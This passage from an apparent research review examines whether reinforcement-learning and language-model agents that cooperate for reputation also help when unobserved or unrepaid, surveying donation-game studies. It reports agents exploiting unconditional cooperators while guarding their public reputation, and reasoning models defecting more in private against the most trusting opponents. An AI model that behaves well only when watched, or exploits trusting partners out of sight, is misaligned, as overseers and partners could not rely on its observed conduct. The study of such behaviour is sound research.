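before any effect on its reputation. Helping therefore pays when s is larger than c/b, even if nobody ever finds out. An agent with a welfare weight of s would give under the same condition, so we can't put help learned under this reward down to reputation alone.

Introspective rewards alone raised cooperation to at most 75 percent. Some agents learned the opposite convention, helping partners labeled "bad" and refusing those labeled "good", because the labels had no built-in meaning. Making 5 percent of the agents seeds as well raised cooperation to at least 90 percent. When the agents also had to learn how to judge each other, reaching 80 percent cooperation required both introspective rewards and 50 percent seed agents.

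In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) took the failure of the unaided agents as a sign that reputation does little for cooperation on its own and works best alongside mechanisms such as punishment. That conclusion now looks too strong, because later agents have learned to cooperate through reputation without punishment.

### Rewarding reputation itself

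Another way to avoid the credit problem is to put reputation directly into the reward. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) did this in Clean Up, a video game in which five players earn points by picking apples. The apples grow back only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Each agent saw the area around it and running records of its own and the other players' cleaning.

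An agent earned points from apples but lost between 2.4 and 3.0 points for each unit by which its cleaning fell below the group average, and only 0.16 to 0.20 points for each unit above it. Agents therefore had a much stronger reason to avoid looking worse than their peers than to avoid doing more than their share.

Groups of agents that could identify each other cleaned more and earned more than anonymous groups, and they took turns at the river. Human groups did the same. Every human participant played under both conditions, so for them the comparison came close to testing whether people help when unobserved. But the agents played only in the condition in which they had trained, so the experiment didn't test what an agent that had learned to protect its reputation would do once nobody could identify it.

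Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents create the reputations themselves. In their method, LR2, 400 agents on a grid each play with four neighbors. One policy decides whether to cooperate, based on the agent's own reputation and those of its neighbors, and another decides how to rate the neighbors. The reward for cooperating or refusing is

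β · r + (1 − β) · P · r,

where r is the game payoff, P is the agent's reputation between 0 and 1, and β sets how much of the payoff doesn't depend on reputation.

Ren and colleagues also trained agents that saw reputations but received only the game payoff. When the payoffs matched a donation game with b/c = 11, these agents cooperated 95 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for LR2. When b/c was about 4.3, their cooperation fell to zero while LR2 still reached 98 percent. Seeing reputations was enough when b/c was high, but agents needed the extra reward to cooperate when it was lower. Cooperators under LR2 also formed clusters on the grid, so they mostly dealt with each other.

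Two later papers criticize this reward. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that multiplying the payoff by reputation also multiplies losses. An agent that helps a partner who refuses to help has a payoff of −1. With β = 0.5, this becomes a reward of −0.5 if the agent's reputation is 0 and −1 if its reputation is 1. An agent with a better reputation therefore loses more by helping alone, which is common early in training. Gains grow in the same way, from 2 to 4 when both players help, so the formula mainly discourages agents from being the first to help.

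Lin and colleagues object that LR2 assumes what it is supposed to demonstrate, because the reward already favors a high reputation. They also found that the published code uses a different formula by default, which adds four times an agent's reputation (4P) to its game payoff. In the harder game, cooperators had reputations of about 0.75 or more and defectors had less than 0.1. Under the default formula, that difference adds at least 2.6 points a round, while helping four neighbors subtracts 1.2. If the published results used this default, helping increased an agent's total reward even if no neighbor ever helped in return.

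An agent trained on that reward has a reason to help someone who can never repay it, as long as its neighbors approve, but not when they can't see the help. Ren and colleagues tested neither situation.

### Training with partners whose interests vary

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, changed the training partners' interests instead of rewarding reputation. In each training episode, Baker randomly grouped the agents and gave them random shares of each other's rewards. Each agent saw only a noisy estimate of who shared rewards with whom, so it often had to judge from a partner's behavior whether they had shared interests. Baker then tested the agents in the original game, where they shared no rewards and were told so.

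The payoffs were those of a donation game in which the helper loses 2 and the partner gains 4. Agents trained only on their own payoff learned to always refuse. Baker's agents cooperated with each other in the test and refused more often when a partner always refused. They had at least learned to reciprocate, but whether sharing rewards also widens an agent's concern for others is a separate question.

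Baker ran two more tests of whether agents had learned indirect reciprocity. In both, two of three agents played each round, and all three could see what happened.

- In the hold-out test, the agent watched until the last round and then met a partner for the first time. The partner had either always helped or always refused. The agent refused the defector much more often than the cooperator, so it was using what it had seen the partner do to others.
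- In the prior-rapport test, the agent first played a few rounds with a cooperative partner. That partner then faced a defector, and finally the agent met both. It helped the cooperative partner more often than the defector, by up to 60 percent in some runs, but it often made mistakes.

Agents trained without uncertainty about their partners' interests failed the hold-out test. To produce the prior-rapport result, agents also had to train against earlier versions of themselves, which exposed them to a wider range of behavior.

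Both tests use situations absent from training, but they measure whether an agent keeps track of reputations. A selfish agent that helped others only to get help later would pass both. This is true even of the hold-out test, which takes place in the last round, because agents couldn't see how long an episode would last.

Baker also put three agents in a physical survival game with enough food for two. Two of them learned to gang up on the third, which suffered up to 90 percent of the deaths in some runs. The same training that produced reciprocity also produced discrimination by group.

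### Learning from payoffs alone

The 2026 systems drop both the seeds and the rewards for reputation. In the September study by Geng and colleagues, 100 Q-learning agents played under image scoring and saw each other's reputations 90 percent of the time. They at first refused everyone, then learned to help recipients with good reputations.

The agents had not learned the whole policy, though. The researchers made them always refuse bad recipients, so they only had to learn what to do with good ones. Selfish agents would have had no reason to refuse bad recipients, because image scoring penalizes every refusal.

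Geng and colleagues' simulations with the leading eight are more convincing. Agents that began by refusing everyone could learn the cooperative action rule that goes with each of the eight norms. When reputations are always visible, these rules are stable if the discount factor γ exceeds c/b. Geng and colleagues attribute the escape from refusal to chance, because each update uses a small batch of interactions in which helping sometimes looks better than it is on average. Anastassacos and colleagues' agents stayed stuck under one of the same norms, but they also learned more slowly and explored at a fixed rate. Neither study tested which difference mattered.

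In COOPER, a system Song and colleagues published in June 2026, agents learn how to assess others as well as how to treat them. Each agent keeps a score for every other agent and updates it using its neighbors' scores and its own last two interactions with that agent. An agent's only reward is the game payoff, although training also pulls its scores toward its neighbors' average.

In one experiment, a single COOPER agent joined nine fixed agents that helped only partners with high reputations. Without COOPER, the nine would never have helped each other. COOPER kept helping them until its reputation passed their threshold and they began to help it back. It then rated them highly, and because its ratings spread through the network, they started helping each other too. COOPER was selfish, but its behavior made everyone better off because it benefited more from cooperative partners.

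When all ten agents were COOPER agents, they also learned to cooperate. On a fully connected network, they developed a norm unlike any of the leading eight, in which they tended to refuse partners they had just cooperated with and to help those they had just refused. Cooperation disappeared when Song and colleagues removed the part of the system that learns from direct interactions, and it fell noticeably when they removed gossip.

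The reciprocity gradient, which Lin and colleagues introduced in May 2026, addresses the credit problem directly. The agent watches its partners and models how each one gives and rates others. It then uses these models to calculate how giving slightly more now would change its later payoffs through every chain of ratings and responses.

Lin and colleagues tested a single learning agent with two fixed partners. One never gave, and the other gave more when its own reputation and the recipient's were higher. To do well, the agent had to choose its gifts carefully and rate its partners in a way that encouraged the second to give. It earned 99 percent of the full-cooperation benchmark, and in all 20 runs it learned to vary both its gifts and its ratings. Standard methods learned constant policies and earned 69 to 80 percent.

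In those runs the same pairs met repeatedly, so part of the incentive was direct reciprocity. When each agent could act as donor to each partner only once per episode, the payoff fell to 79 percent of the benchmark. The agent still gave according to reputation, but it now rated everyone the same. The training signal for its ratings was five times weaker because it seldom met a partner again after rating them.

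This change stopped the recipient from repaying the donor but still let third parties reward the donor. It therefore shows that the agent can learn indirect reciprocity, but it doesn't test whether the agent would help someone who can never repay. The agent also learned its policy under the new rules, whereas a transfer test would have changed the rules after training.

### What the agents do with partners they can exploit

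The best available evidence about these agents' concern for others is how they treat partners who will help them anyway. Song and colleagues placed a COOPER agent among two unconditional cooperators, two agents that helped only partners with good reputations, and five that mostly copied their partner's last move. The COOPER agent helped the unconditional cooperators slightly less often than the other two types, which it helped at a high rate. Song and colleagues explain that the agent was exploiting the unconditional cooperators, but that refusing them every time would have damaged its reputation with the others.

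An impartial agent would have had no reason to make this distinction. The fixed agents raised a player's score for every gift and lowered it for every refusal, so refusing an unconditional cooperator didn't punish anything or deter anyone. The COOPER agent gave less where it lost little by doing so, as we would expect from an agent that helps for its own benefit.

Lin and colleagues trained their agent in a game where both players choose at the same time and a player who refuses a helpful partner earns the highest payoff, 5. Their agent instead learned to exploit partners in good standing, even though these partners used stern judging, which lowers the standing of anyone who refuses to help a good player. This also counts against the simpler explanation that the agent had learned to help anyone in good standing.

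In both experiments, observers could see the refusals. An agent that gives less while others are watching would probably give far less in private, but neither group tested this by removing the observers.

### Why always helping can be a failure to learn

Some agents end up helping everybody. This seems to be the closest thing to impartial concern that these experiments could produce, but several explanations that don't involve such concern could also account for it.

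Always helping can be the policy that earns an agent the most reward. Lin and colleagues trained their agent with partners who gave in proportion to the recipient's reputation and recorded every gift at face value. Each gift then brought back more than the agent gave up, whoever received it, and the agent learned to give nearly the maximum to everyone.

An agent may also have failed to learn whom it could profitably refuse. Under simple standing, when 5 percent of recipients have bad reputations, learning to help raises an agent's payoff by 4 every two rounds, while learning to refuse those recipients adds only 0.05. Random variation in payoffs can easily hide such a small gain, so training may stop before the agent learns to tell recipients apart.

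Lin and colleagues saw a failure of this kind even where distinguishing good from bad recipients was worth much more. When their agent had to learn both gifts and ratings among partners who used stern judging, it mostly gave to everyone and earned 73 percent of the benchmark. In a separate experiment where it learned only its gifts, the agent learned to distinguish good from bad recipients in seven of ten runs and earned about 3.06 per interaction in those runs. In the other three, it ended with a constant policy and earned about 2.22. The agent had the same selfish reward in all ten runs, so the constant policies reflect how well it learned and aren't evidence about concern for others.

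Too little exploration can produce cooperation as well. Geng and colleagues analyzed two identical Q-learners in a game with no reputations and no memory, where refusing is always better. If both start with high enough expectations of cooperating, they can keep cooperating most of the time as long as their exploration rate is below

1 − √(c/b),

or about 55 percent in the example. The two agents learn in step, so each usually cooperates when the other does, and cooperation looks more profitable to both of them than it is. Geng and colleagues showed that this apparent cooperation disappears once the agents explore enough.

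Selfish agents can also learn to help unconditionally when the state of their environment depends on it. In another of Geng and colleagues' games, a gift is worth 5 in a productive environment and 2 in a degraded one. Any refusal degrades the environment, and only mutual help restores it. Always cooperating is then stable if γ is larger than c divided by the difference between the two benefits, which is one third here. It is not stable in their ordinary repeated game, where the benefit never changes.

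An agent that always helps would pass all four transfer tests, whatever the reason for its policy, so the tests need controls. Two suitable controls are a case where refusing to help would deter a defector and a case where the agent would lose more by giving than the recipient gains. An impartial agent refuses in both cases, while one that helps indiscriminately gives.

### The transfer tests that remain

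None of these studies ran any of the four transfer tests in full. The table lists the closest each one came.

| Study | What the agent observes | What it is rewarded for | Closest transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | reputations | own payoff, with an introspective reward in some runs | none |
| McKee and colleagues | nearby area, records of cleaning | apples, minus a penalty for differing from the average | unobserved act, but agents never switched conditions |
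| Baker | past actions, noisy signs of shared interests | randomly shared payoffs | unconditional cooperator, in a two-player game |
| Ren and colleagues | own and neighbors' reputations | payoff adjusted by reputation | none |
| Song and colleagues | own and neighbors' assessments, recent interactions | own payoff | unconditional cooperator, in public |
| Lin and colleagues | ratings and past gifts | own payoff | partners in good standing, in public |
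| Geng and colleagues | reputations, when visible | own payoff | none |

Baker's two-player game is the only case in which an agent could exploit an unconditional cooperator with nobody else watching. His agents refused the cooperator less often than a constant defector. But they could not know that the cooperator wouldn't retaliate, so they may have held back out of caution.

No study moved a trained agent from public to private giving, introduced a recipient who could never give, or added an outsider and had the group's observers ignore how agents treated them. In the reputation games, every agent could expect to benefit from its reputation later.

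Most of the agents lack the information they would need to respond to these tests, so changing the game alone would not be enough. The agents in the donation games have no input indicating whether anyone will learn of a gift, or whether a recipient will ever be a donor. If an experimenter secretly switched off the observers, a reputation seeker and an impartial helper would both behave as before. Measuring a welfare weight by changing b and c has the same problem, since these agents learn at fixed values and don't observe them.

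Giving the agent a signal that marks acts as private creates another problem. If the agent learned what the signal means by making private gifts, it would also learn to stop making them, since they don't improve its reputation. An experimenter could instead teach the signal by having the agent watch other donors, whose reputations never change after a private act. The agent's first private gift or refusal would then show how it uses that knowledge before any reward has trained it to give or refuse in private.

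## What language-model agents do when reputation is at stake

The agents we have looked at so far began training with no habits, so whatever they learned about helping came from their rewards. A language model has already learned to predict a vast amount of human writing, including stories about kindness and textbooks on game theory, and its developers have then trained it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. When a researcher describes a donation game in a prompt, the model doesn't change as it plays, so its choices show the habits it already had rather than what reputation has taught it.

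*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that experiments show that groups of language models can sustain norms, but don't reveal what the models themselves take to be at stake. Models may also recognize the game, because a prompt that mentions a public goods game resembles passages in their training text.

Many researchers also tell the model to maximize its own points, so a model that refuses to help may just be following that instruction. Help that doesn't increase its points is more informative, because the instruction can't explain it.

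### An early experiment with generations of agents

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied whether groups of language models could develop indirect reciprocity. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, decided how much to give each other over twelve rounds, and could see what their peers had recently done. The half with the higher scores survived into the next generation. New agents read the survivors' advice and scores before writing their own strategies, so the written strategies evolved while the model stayed the same.

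Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned much more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than groups of GPT-4o agents. Results also varied between runs of the same model. All three models are now old, but the experiment showed early on that the choice of model can matter as much as the rules of the game. Zhu and colleagues point out that the game had a fixed length, so perfectly selfish players would have had no reason to give. The Claude agents' success therefore can't be explained by selfish players finding an equilibrium.

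### Reputation did less than contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reputation with other ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one set up as a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In every prompt, they told the model to maximize its own total points. The four games included a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time and a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2.

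When the models played a game only once, the newer ones almost always refused to cooperate. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, but at least some of that cooperation was random rather than generous. In some of its written reasoning, GPT-4o worked out that one action was better whatever the other player did, and then picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average, where 0 percent means everyone defects and 100 percent means everyone cooperates.

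| Mechanism | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, showing partners' records and those of their past partners | 23% |
| Reputation, showing only partners' own records | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that chooses for players who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts that set payments for each action | 80% |

Reputation gave the models enough reason to cooperate. Each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, so on average four more rounds followed. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gains 1 immediately, but if others stop cooperating in response, the player loses 1 in each later round, for an expected loss of 4.

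The models punished bad records, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had just defected. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so a good record brought little reward. Partners lacked a history only at the start of a game, so part of this gap may reflect a general decline in cooperation over the game, regardless of what partners did.

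Other results suggest that the models weren't carefully building their reputations for future benefit. When reputation was at stake, they cooperated more if another round was less likely, even though a good reputation is less useful when fewer rounds are expected. Showing them more of the past also reduced cooperation. Their written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58 percent of cases but didn't mention reciprocity.

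### Gossip, and models that give when it doesn't pay

Zhu and colleagues had much more success with reputation when they let agents describe each other in words. They told every agent that only its own payoff mattered because, by their account, some agents in an earlier system, *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), were altruistic from the start. Nine agents played a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1 for 36 rounds, and no pair met twice. After each round, the recipient could post a public message about the donor, in a tone that ranged from praise to harsh criticism.

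The researchers varied whether agents could gossip and whether the game had a known last round. The proofs described earlier show that helping can be an equilibrium only when agents can gossip and there is no known last round, which is the condition in the last column below. The other two columns show how often each model gave when perfectly selfish players would not.

| Model | Gossip, known end | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end |
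|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini (chat) | 96% | 36% | 99% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick (chat) | 54% | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (chat) | 0% | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 69% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow incentives, while chat models often give even when the incentives don't favor it. The table fits the claim about reasoning models well, but the claim about chat models depends mostly on two of the four, GPT-4o Mini and LLaMA 4 Maverick. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused to give in both unfavorable conditions, with its reasoning mode on or off.

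Some models also failed to give when giving would have benefited them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite once explained a refusal by writing that nothing it did now could bring a future reward, although gossip made such a reward possible. DeepSeek's reasoning mode, by contrast, compared the 1 it would save by refusing with the gifts of 5 it would later lose.

The condition without gossip comes close to the unobserved-act test. The prompt specified that nobody else would see or hear about the donor's action, and the recipient could never repay the gift. GPT-4o Mini still gave 36 percent of the time, against its instructions. Adding gossip raised its giving to 99 percent. Concern for recipients doesn't explain that increase, because a recipient gains 5 from a gift with or without gossip.

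Calculation doesn't fully explain the pattern either. With a known end, early gifts could still have benefited the donor if other agents rewarded them, but gifts at the end could not. Each agent was a donor only four times, so at a rate of 96 percent, few could have refused to give at the end. With gossip, the prompt included a notice that a message about the donor would stay on record permanently. GPT-4o Mini may have taken this notice as a sign that it ought to behave well, without working out whether a good record would benefit it.

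The refusals are harder to interpret. In a related game, Zhu and colleagues told agents in the prompt that others' welfare "carries no intrinsic weight", which amounts to setting w = 0. A model that refuses in private under these instructions is following them, so its refusal is weak evidence of what it would do without them.

### The same choice in public and in private

A more direct way to measure concern for reputation is to keep the decision the same and change only whether others will learn of it. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) did this in *SODE* with five small open models: three reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think) and two ordinary instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B).

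The models played one round of a prisoner's dilemma against a stranger with a public score between −5 and 5. The prompt said that future opponents would see the model's choice in half of 1,000 trials, and that the choice was anonymous in the other half.

| | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation in public | 11.6 points | 3.9 points |
| Extra cooperation with high scorers over low scorers | 53.2 points | 37.2 points |

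Being watched made only a modest difference, so most of the models' cooperation must have had another cause. Impartial concern is an unlikely one, because the models' choices depended so much on the opponent's score. The payoffs show why. Two cooperators each get 3 and two defectors each get 1, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Choosing to cooperate therefore lowers a player's payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 3 if the other cooperates, but lowers it by only 1 and raises the other's by 4 if the other defects.

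A player with a welfare weight above 2/3 cooperates whether it expects its opponent to cooperate or defect. With a weight between 1/4 and 2/3, it cooperates only with opponents it expects to defect, because they gain more from it and the player gives up less. Equal concern for everyone would therefore lead a player to ignore scores in private or to favor *low* scorers. The models favored high scorers, as they would if they followed a rule like "cooperate with cooperators" or gave more weight to people with better records.

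Jung and colleagues also noticed that in private, reasoning models sometimes defected more against opponents with a perfect score of 5 than against those with a 4. They suggest the models were exploiting the most trusting partners once their own reputations were safe. In ten private trials with no information about the opponent, the reasoning models cooperated 60 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned models 20 percent, but ten trials are too few to rely on.

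Another experiment resembles the test with an unconditional cooperator. Five copies of a model played each other in ten-round matches without knowing who their partners were. In some groups, Jung and colleagues told two of the five to keep cooperating and forgive most defections. The table shows how much more or less the other three cooperated than copies in groups where none received these instructions.

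| Model | Change in cooperation |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +11.8 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +0.9 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | −8.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −11.5 points |

The two instruction-tuned models became less cooperative when some of their partners were more forgiving. Concern for others would not explain this, but it is also unclear whether the models were deliberately taking advantage of those partners. Llama also behaved oddly in matches against fixed strategies, cooperating 28 points more often after its partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated. Jung and colleagues call such behavior "passive compliance".

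### Training language models on their own payoff

Prompting can't show what a language model would learn from rewards, so some researchers have trained models in the games. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in three two-player games. The same players met repeatedly, which allowed direct reciprocity, but there were no third parties and so no reputations.

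In one game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the researchers labeled the moves A and B instead of "cooperate" and "defect" so that the models couldn't rely on the names. In another, Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages and then divide coins worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. Both players do best over time if they tell the truth and always give the coins to the one who values them more.

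With ordinary reinforcement learning, every model became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models initially earned more than two constant defectors would, but lost this advantage during training. Piche and colleagues say that training removed the models' cooperative habits. That may be right, but the higher initial earnings are weak evidence for it, because two players choosing at random would also earn more than constant defectors.

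In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told the truth about their private information and then tried to take all the coins. Piche and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. A hand of rock, paper or scissors decided who valued the coins more. The small model learned to claim that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and gave up coins.

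Ordinary training failed here for much the same reason that early Q-learning agents failed to learn about reputation. Each model treated its partner as a fixed part of the environment, and so missed the way its own behavior changed what the partner did later. Piche and colleagues therefore turned to a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how strongly training reinforces each act. An act's "advantage" is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces an act according to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

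A₁ + βγS · A₂,

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, S is the discounted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, and β sets the strength of the added term.

The factor βγS works like a welfare weight that depends on how well the agent has been doing. Suppose an act leaves the agent 0.5 worse off than expected and its partner 2 better off. If things have been going well and the factor is 0.5, the total is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so training encourages the act. If they have been going badly and the factor is −0.5, the total is −1.5, so training discourages it. The agent learns to be good to its partner while the partner is good to it, and to punish the partner otherwise. Advantage Alignment gets this cooperation from agents that each still pursue their own payoff, whereas other researchers have fine-tuned models on explicitly moral rewards.

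In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and defected against agents that always defected. In Trust-and-Split, new agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent couldn't exploit it and learned to cooperate.

The agents were less kind to partners they could exploit. In the third game, where players divide hats, books and balls without talking, full cooperation would earn each player about 128. Against partners who always cooperated, the Advantage Alignment agents averaged 134 and their partners 103. Across the project, two of every eight training runs turned greedy, which may account for much of this difference. If two of the runs here played like constant defectors, the agents in the other six would still average about 131 to their partners' 114. An agent with a welfare weight of 1 would have no reason to take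 more from a partner who always cooperates.

### What ordinary post-training does

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. Developers then often use reinforcement learning or a related method to make the model produce answers that people or automatic graders prefer. They don't usually train it to win donation games.

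*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how these stages affect cooperation in seven families of open models. It compared versions from before post-training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after the later stage. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds in seven games. The prompts told them that another round was 99 percent likely and that they should maximize their long-run points.

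In the donation game, each of three players could pay c to give b to both of the others. The models gave as follows when they could see the last 40 rounds:

| Total benefit of a gift, relative to its cost | Before post-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After the later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 54.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| 2.0 | 52.9% | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 1.4 | 53.7% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| 1.1 | 54.3% | 13.4% | 8.7% |

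Post-training greatly reduced giving, and most of the drop had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Before post-training, the models gave about half the time whatever the benefit, as we would expect if they were choosing more or less at random. The drop therefore doesn't show that they had cared about each other and then stopped. In some other games, they cooperated far more than half the time, so chance can't explain all of their behavior.

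Post-training also made cooperation fall more when models could see a longer history. Liu and colleagues compared cooperation when models could see two earlier rounds and when they could see forty. In six games with two possible actions, the longer history lowered cooperation by an average of 1.2 points before post-training, 8.1 points after supervised fine-tuning and 10.9 points after the later stage. The researchers suggest that models may respond to a partner's defection by defecting themselves, which gives the partner a reason to do the same.

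A model's answer to a single question can be misleading. In one-off decisions about whether to contribute to a public good, models from the later training stage cooperated 8.6 points more than models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, but in repeated play they cooperated 0.8 points less.

Liu and colleagues also described scripted histories to the models and asked for single decisions, telling them either that this was the last round or that the game would almost certainly continue. In the donation game, giving averaged 61 percent in the last round and 64 percent otherwise across all three training stages. If the models had been giving to receive help later, nearly all of that giving should have disappeared in the last round.

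A last-round public goods game tested how the models responded to records of earlier play when their choices could no longer influence anyone. Contributing always lowered the player's own payoff and raised the group's total, so a selfish agent would never contribute and an impartial agent always would. After supervised fine-tuning, the models contributed about 52 percent of the time without the records and 36 percent with them. After the later stage, the figures were about 47 and 35 percent, although the effect of the records varied widely between families. Many of these models still seem to have been reacting to how others had behaved.

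### Concern, compliance or imitation

Some models help even when helping doesn't benefit them. They may have learned real concern for others, since human writing contains a great deal of it and developers reward models for being helpful. Or they may help because the prompt seems to call for it, or because people in their training text usually help in similar situations. I expect these two explanations to differ on the four transfer tests as follows.

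| Test | Impartial concern | Compliance with the prompt | Imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unobserved act | gives as often as in public | depends on whether the wording suggests giving | gives less than in public |
| Recipient who can never repay | gives | depends on the wording | gives, especially if the recipient is in need |
| Outsider to the group | gives as readily as to a member | depends on the wording | gives less than to a member |
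| Unconditional cooperator | gives | depends on the wording | often gives, because the recipient seems deserving |

The outsider test best distinguishes concern from imitation. Qi and colleagues found that people give much more weight to those close to them, so models that copy people should do the same. Some models do favor their own group, and *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) offers an explanation. The unconditional cooperator is less useful here, because we would expect the model to usually give whether it is concerned for others or imitating people.

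An experimenter can detect compliance by keeping the test the same and changing the instructions. If a model gives when the prompt asks it to be reasonable but refuses when the prompt asks it to maximize its points, its welfare weight comes at least partly from the prompt. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models given selfish instructions refused almost every time. This suggests that such instructions can have a strong effect, but we can't tell how much of the refusal they caused without a comparison under neutral instructions.

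The experimental results so far fit compliance and imitation better than impartial concern. GPT-4o Mini gave far more when the prompt mentioned gossip, although recipients gained the same amount either way. In tests by Jung and colleagues, models favored strangers with good records, and in tests by Liu and colleagues, models still responded to what had happened earlier when playing a last round. People often behave in these ways too, but an agent that gave everyone's welfare equal weight would not.

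A serious objection to using any of these games to measure concern is that the recipient is usually another copy of the model and the points are worthless. A model that cared deeply about people could reasonably treat the game as a puzzle and play to win, just as a kind person may bluff at poker. We could then infer little from its refusals about how it treats people who could really benefit. Its giving would also be weak evidence of concern, because giving away worthless points is no sacrifice. A more convincing test would give the model something it needs for its own task, such as limited computing time, and let it use some of that on a task that matters to someone else.

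Such a test should also include gifts that cost the giver more than they benefit others, to detect a model that has merely learned to favor giving. Liu and colleagues' donation game had no such gifts, since the total benefit was always at least 1.1 times the cost.

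## When a habit of helping outlasts its reward

An agent may help even when it gains nothing, because helping usually benefits it and it doesn't check each time. Someone who tips well at their regular café may tip just as well in a city they will never visit again. If checking takes effort or is often wrong, an agent can do better by helping habitually than by choosing when to help. This is the strongest reason to expect that agents that learn to help for the sake of reputation will also help people who can't return it.

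### What it is worth to tell the cases apart

Let p be the share of encounters in which helping brings a return worth b, whether from the recipient or from others who hear about it. In the other encounters, helping brings nothing back. An agent that always helps gives up c every time and gains b with probability p, so it gains pb − c on average. An agent that never helps gains nothing. Always helping is therefore better when

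p > c/b.

An agent that always knew which case it was in would help only when helping paid, and would gain p(b − c). The difference between this and the gain from always helping is

p(b − c) − (pb − c) = c(1 − p),

which is the most the agent should pay per encounter to find out. Knowing changes what it does only in the share 1 − p of encounters that bring no return, and there it saves c.

With b = 5, c = 1 and p = 0.6, an agent that always helps gains 2 per encounter, and perfect knowledge would raise that to 2.4. The agent should check if checking lowers the payoff by 0.1, which leaves 2.3, but not if it lowers the payoff by 0.5, which leaves 1.9.

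Checks can also be wrong. If a check is right with probability y, the agent saves c in only a share y of the encounters that bring no return. In a share 1 − y of the encounters that would have paid, it wrongly refuses and loses b − c. The check is then worth

(1 − p)yc − p(1 − y)(b − c).

In the example, a check that is right 90 percent of the time is worth 0.12, compared with 0.4 for a perfect check. If its accuracy is below about 86 percent, the agent should ignore it even if it is free. Errors do more damage when returns are more valuable, and with b = 10, even the 90 percent accurate check leaves the agent worse off.

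### Generosity from uncertainty

In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) simulated this problem for direct reciprocity. Populations of 500 agents evolved for 10,000 generations. Some pairs met only once and others repeatedly, and each agent saw an imperfect cue to which kind of pair it was in. Agents that cooperated used tit-for-tat, which helps in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.

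The agents formed the most accurate belief the cue allowed. Evolution then determined how often they cooperated when they believed they would never meet the partner again. This rate started close to zero. The table shows the final rates when half of all pairs met only once and b was three times c.

| Average length of repeated relationships | Chance that a belief in a single meeting is wrong | Cooperation despite that belief |
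|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 16% | 87% |
| 10 rounds | 16% | 96% |
| 10 rounds | 7% | 47% |

The payoffs explain these results. With a cooperative partner, ten rounds of mutual help bring 10 × (3 − 1) = 20, while refusing brings 3 once and ends the cooperation. Refusing loses 17 if the relationship would have lasted and gains only 1 if it wouldn't. Helping has the higher expected payoff when the chance of meeting again exceeds 1 in 18, or about 5.6 percent. The agents in the last row were just above this threshold, which may be why they cooperated about half the time.

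In a second set of simulations, Delton and colleagues let evolution change how much evidence agents needed before treating a meeting as a one-time encounter. Under similar conditions, agents came to cooperate in about 60 percent of one-time encounters and to refuse to cooperate in 1 percent of repeated ones. The simulations left out third parties, but Delton and colleagues expect the same logic to apply when an agent can't be sure that nobody is watching.

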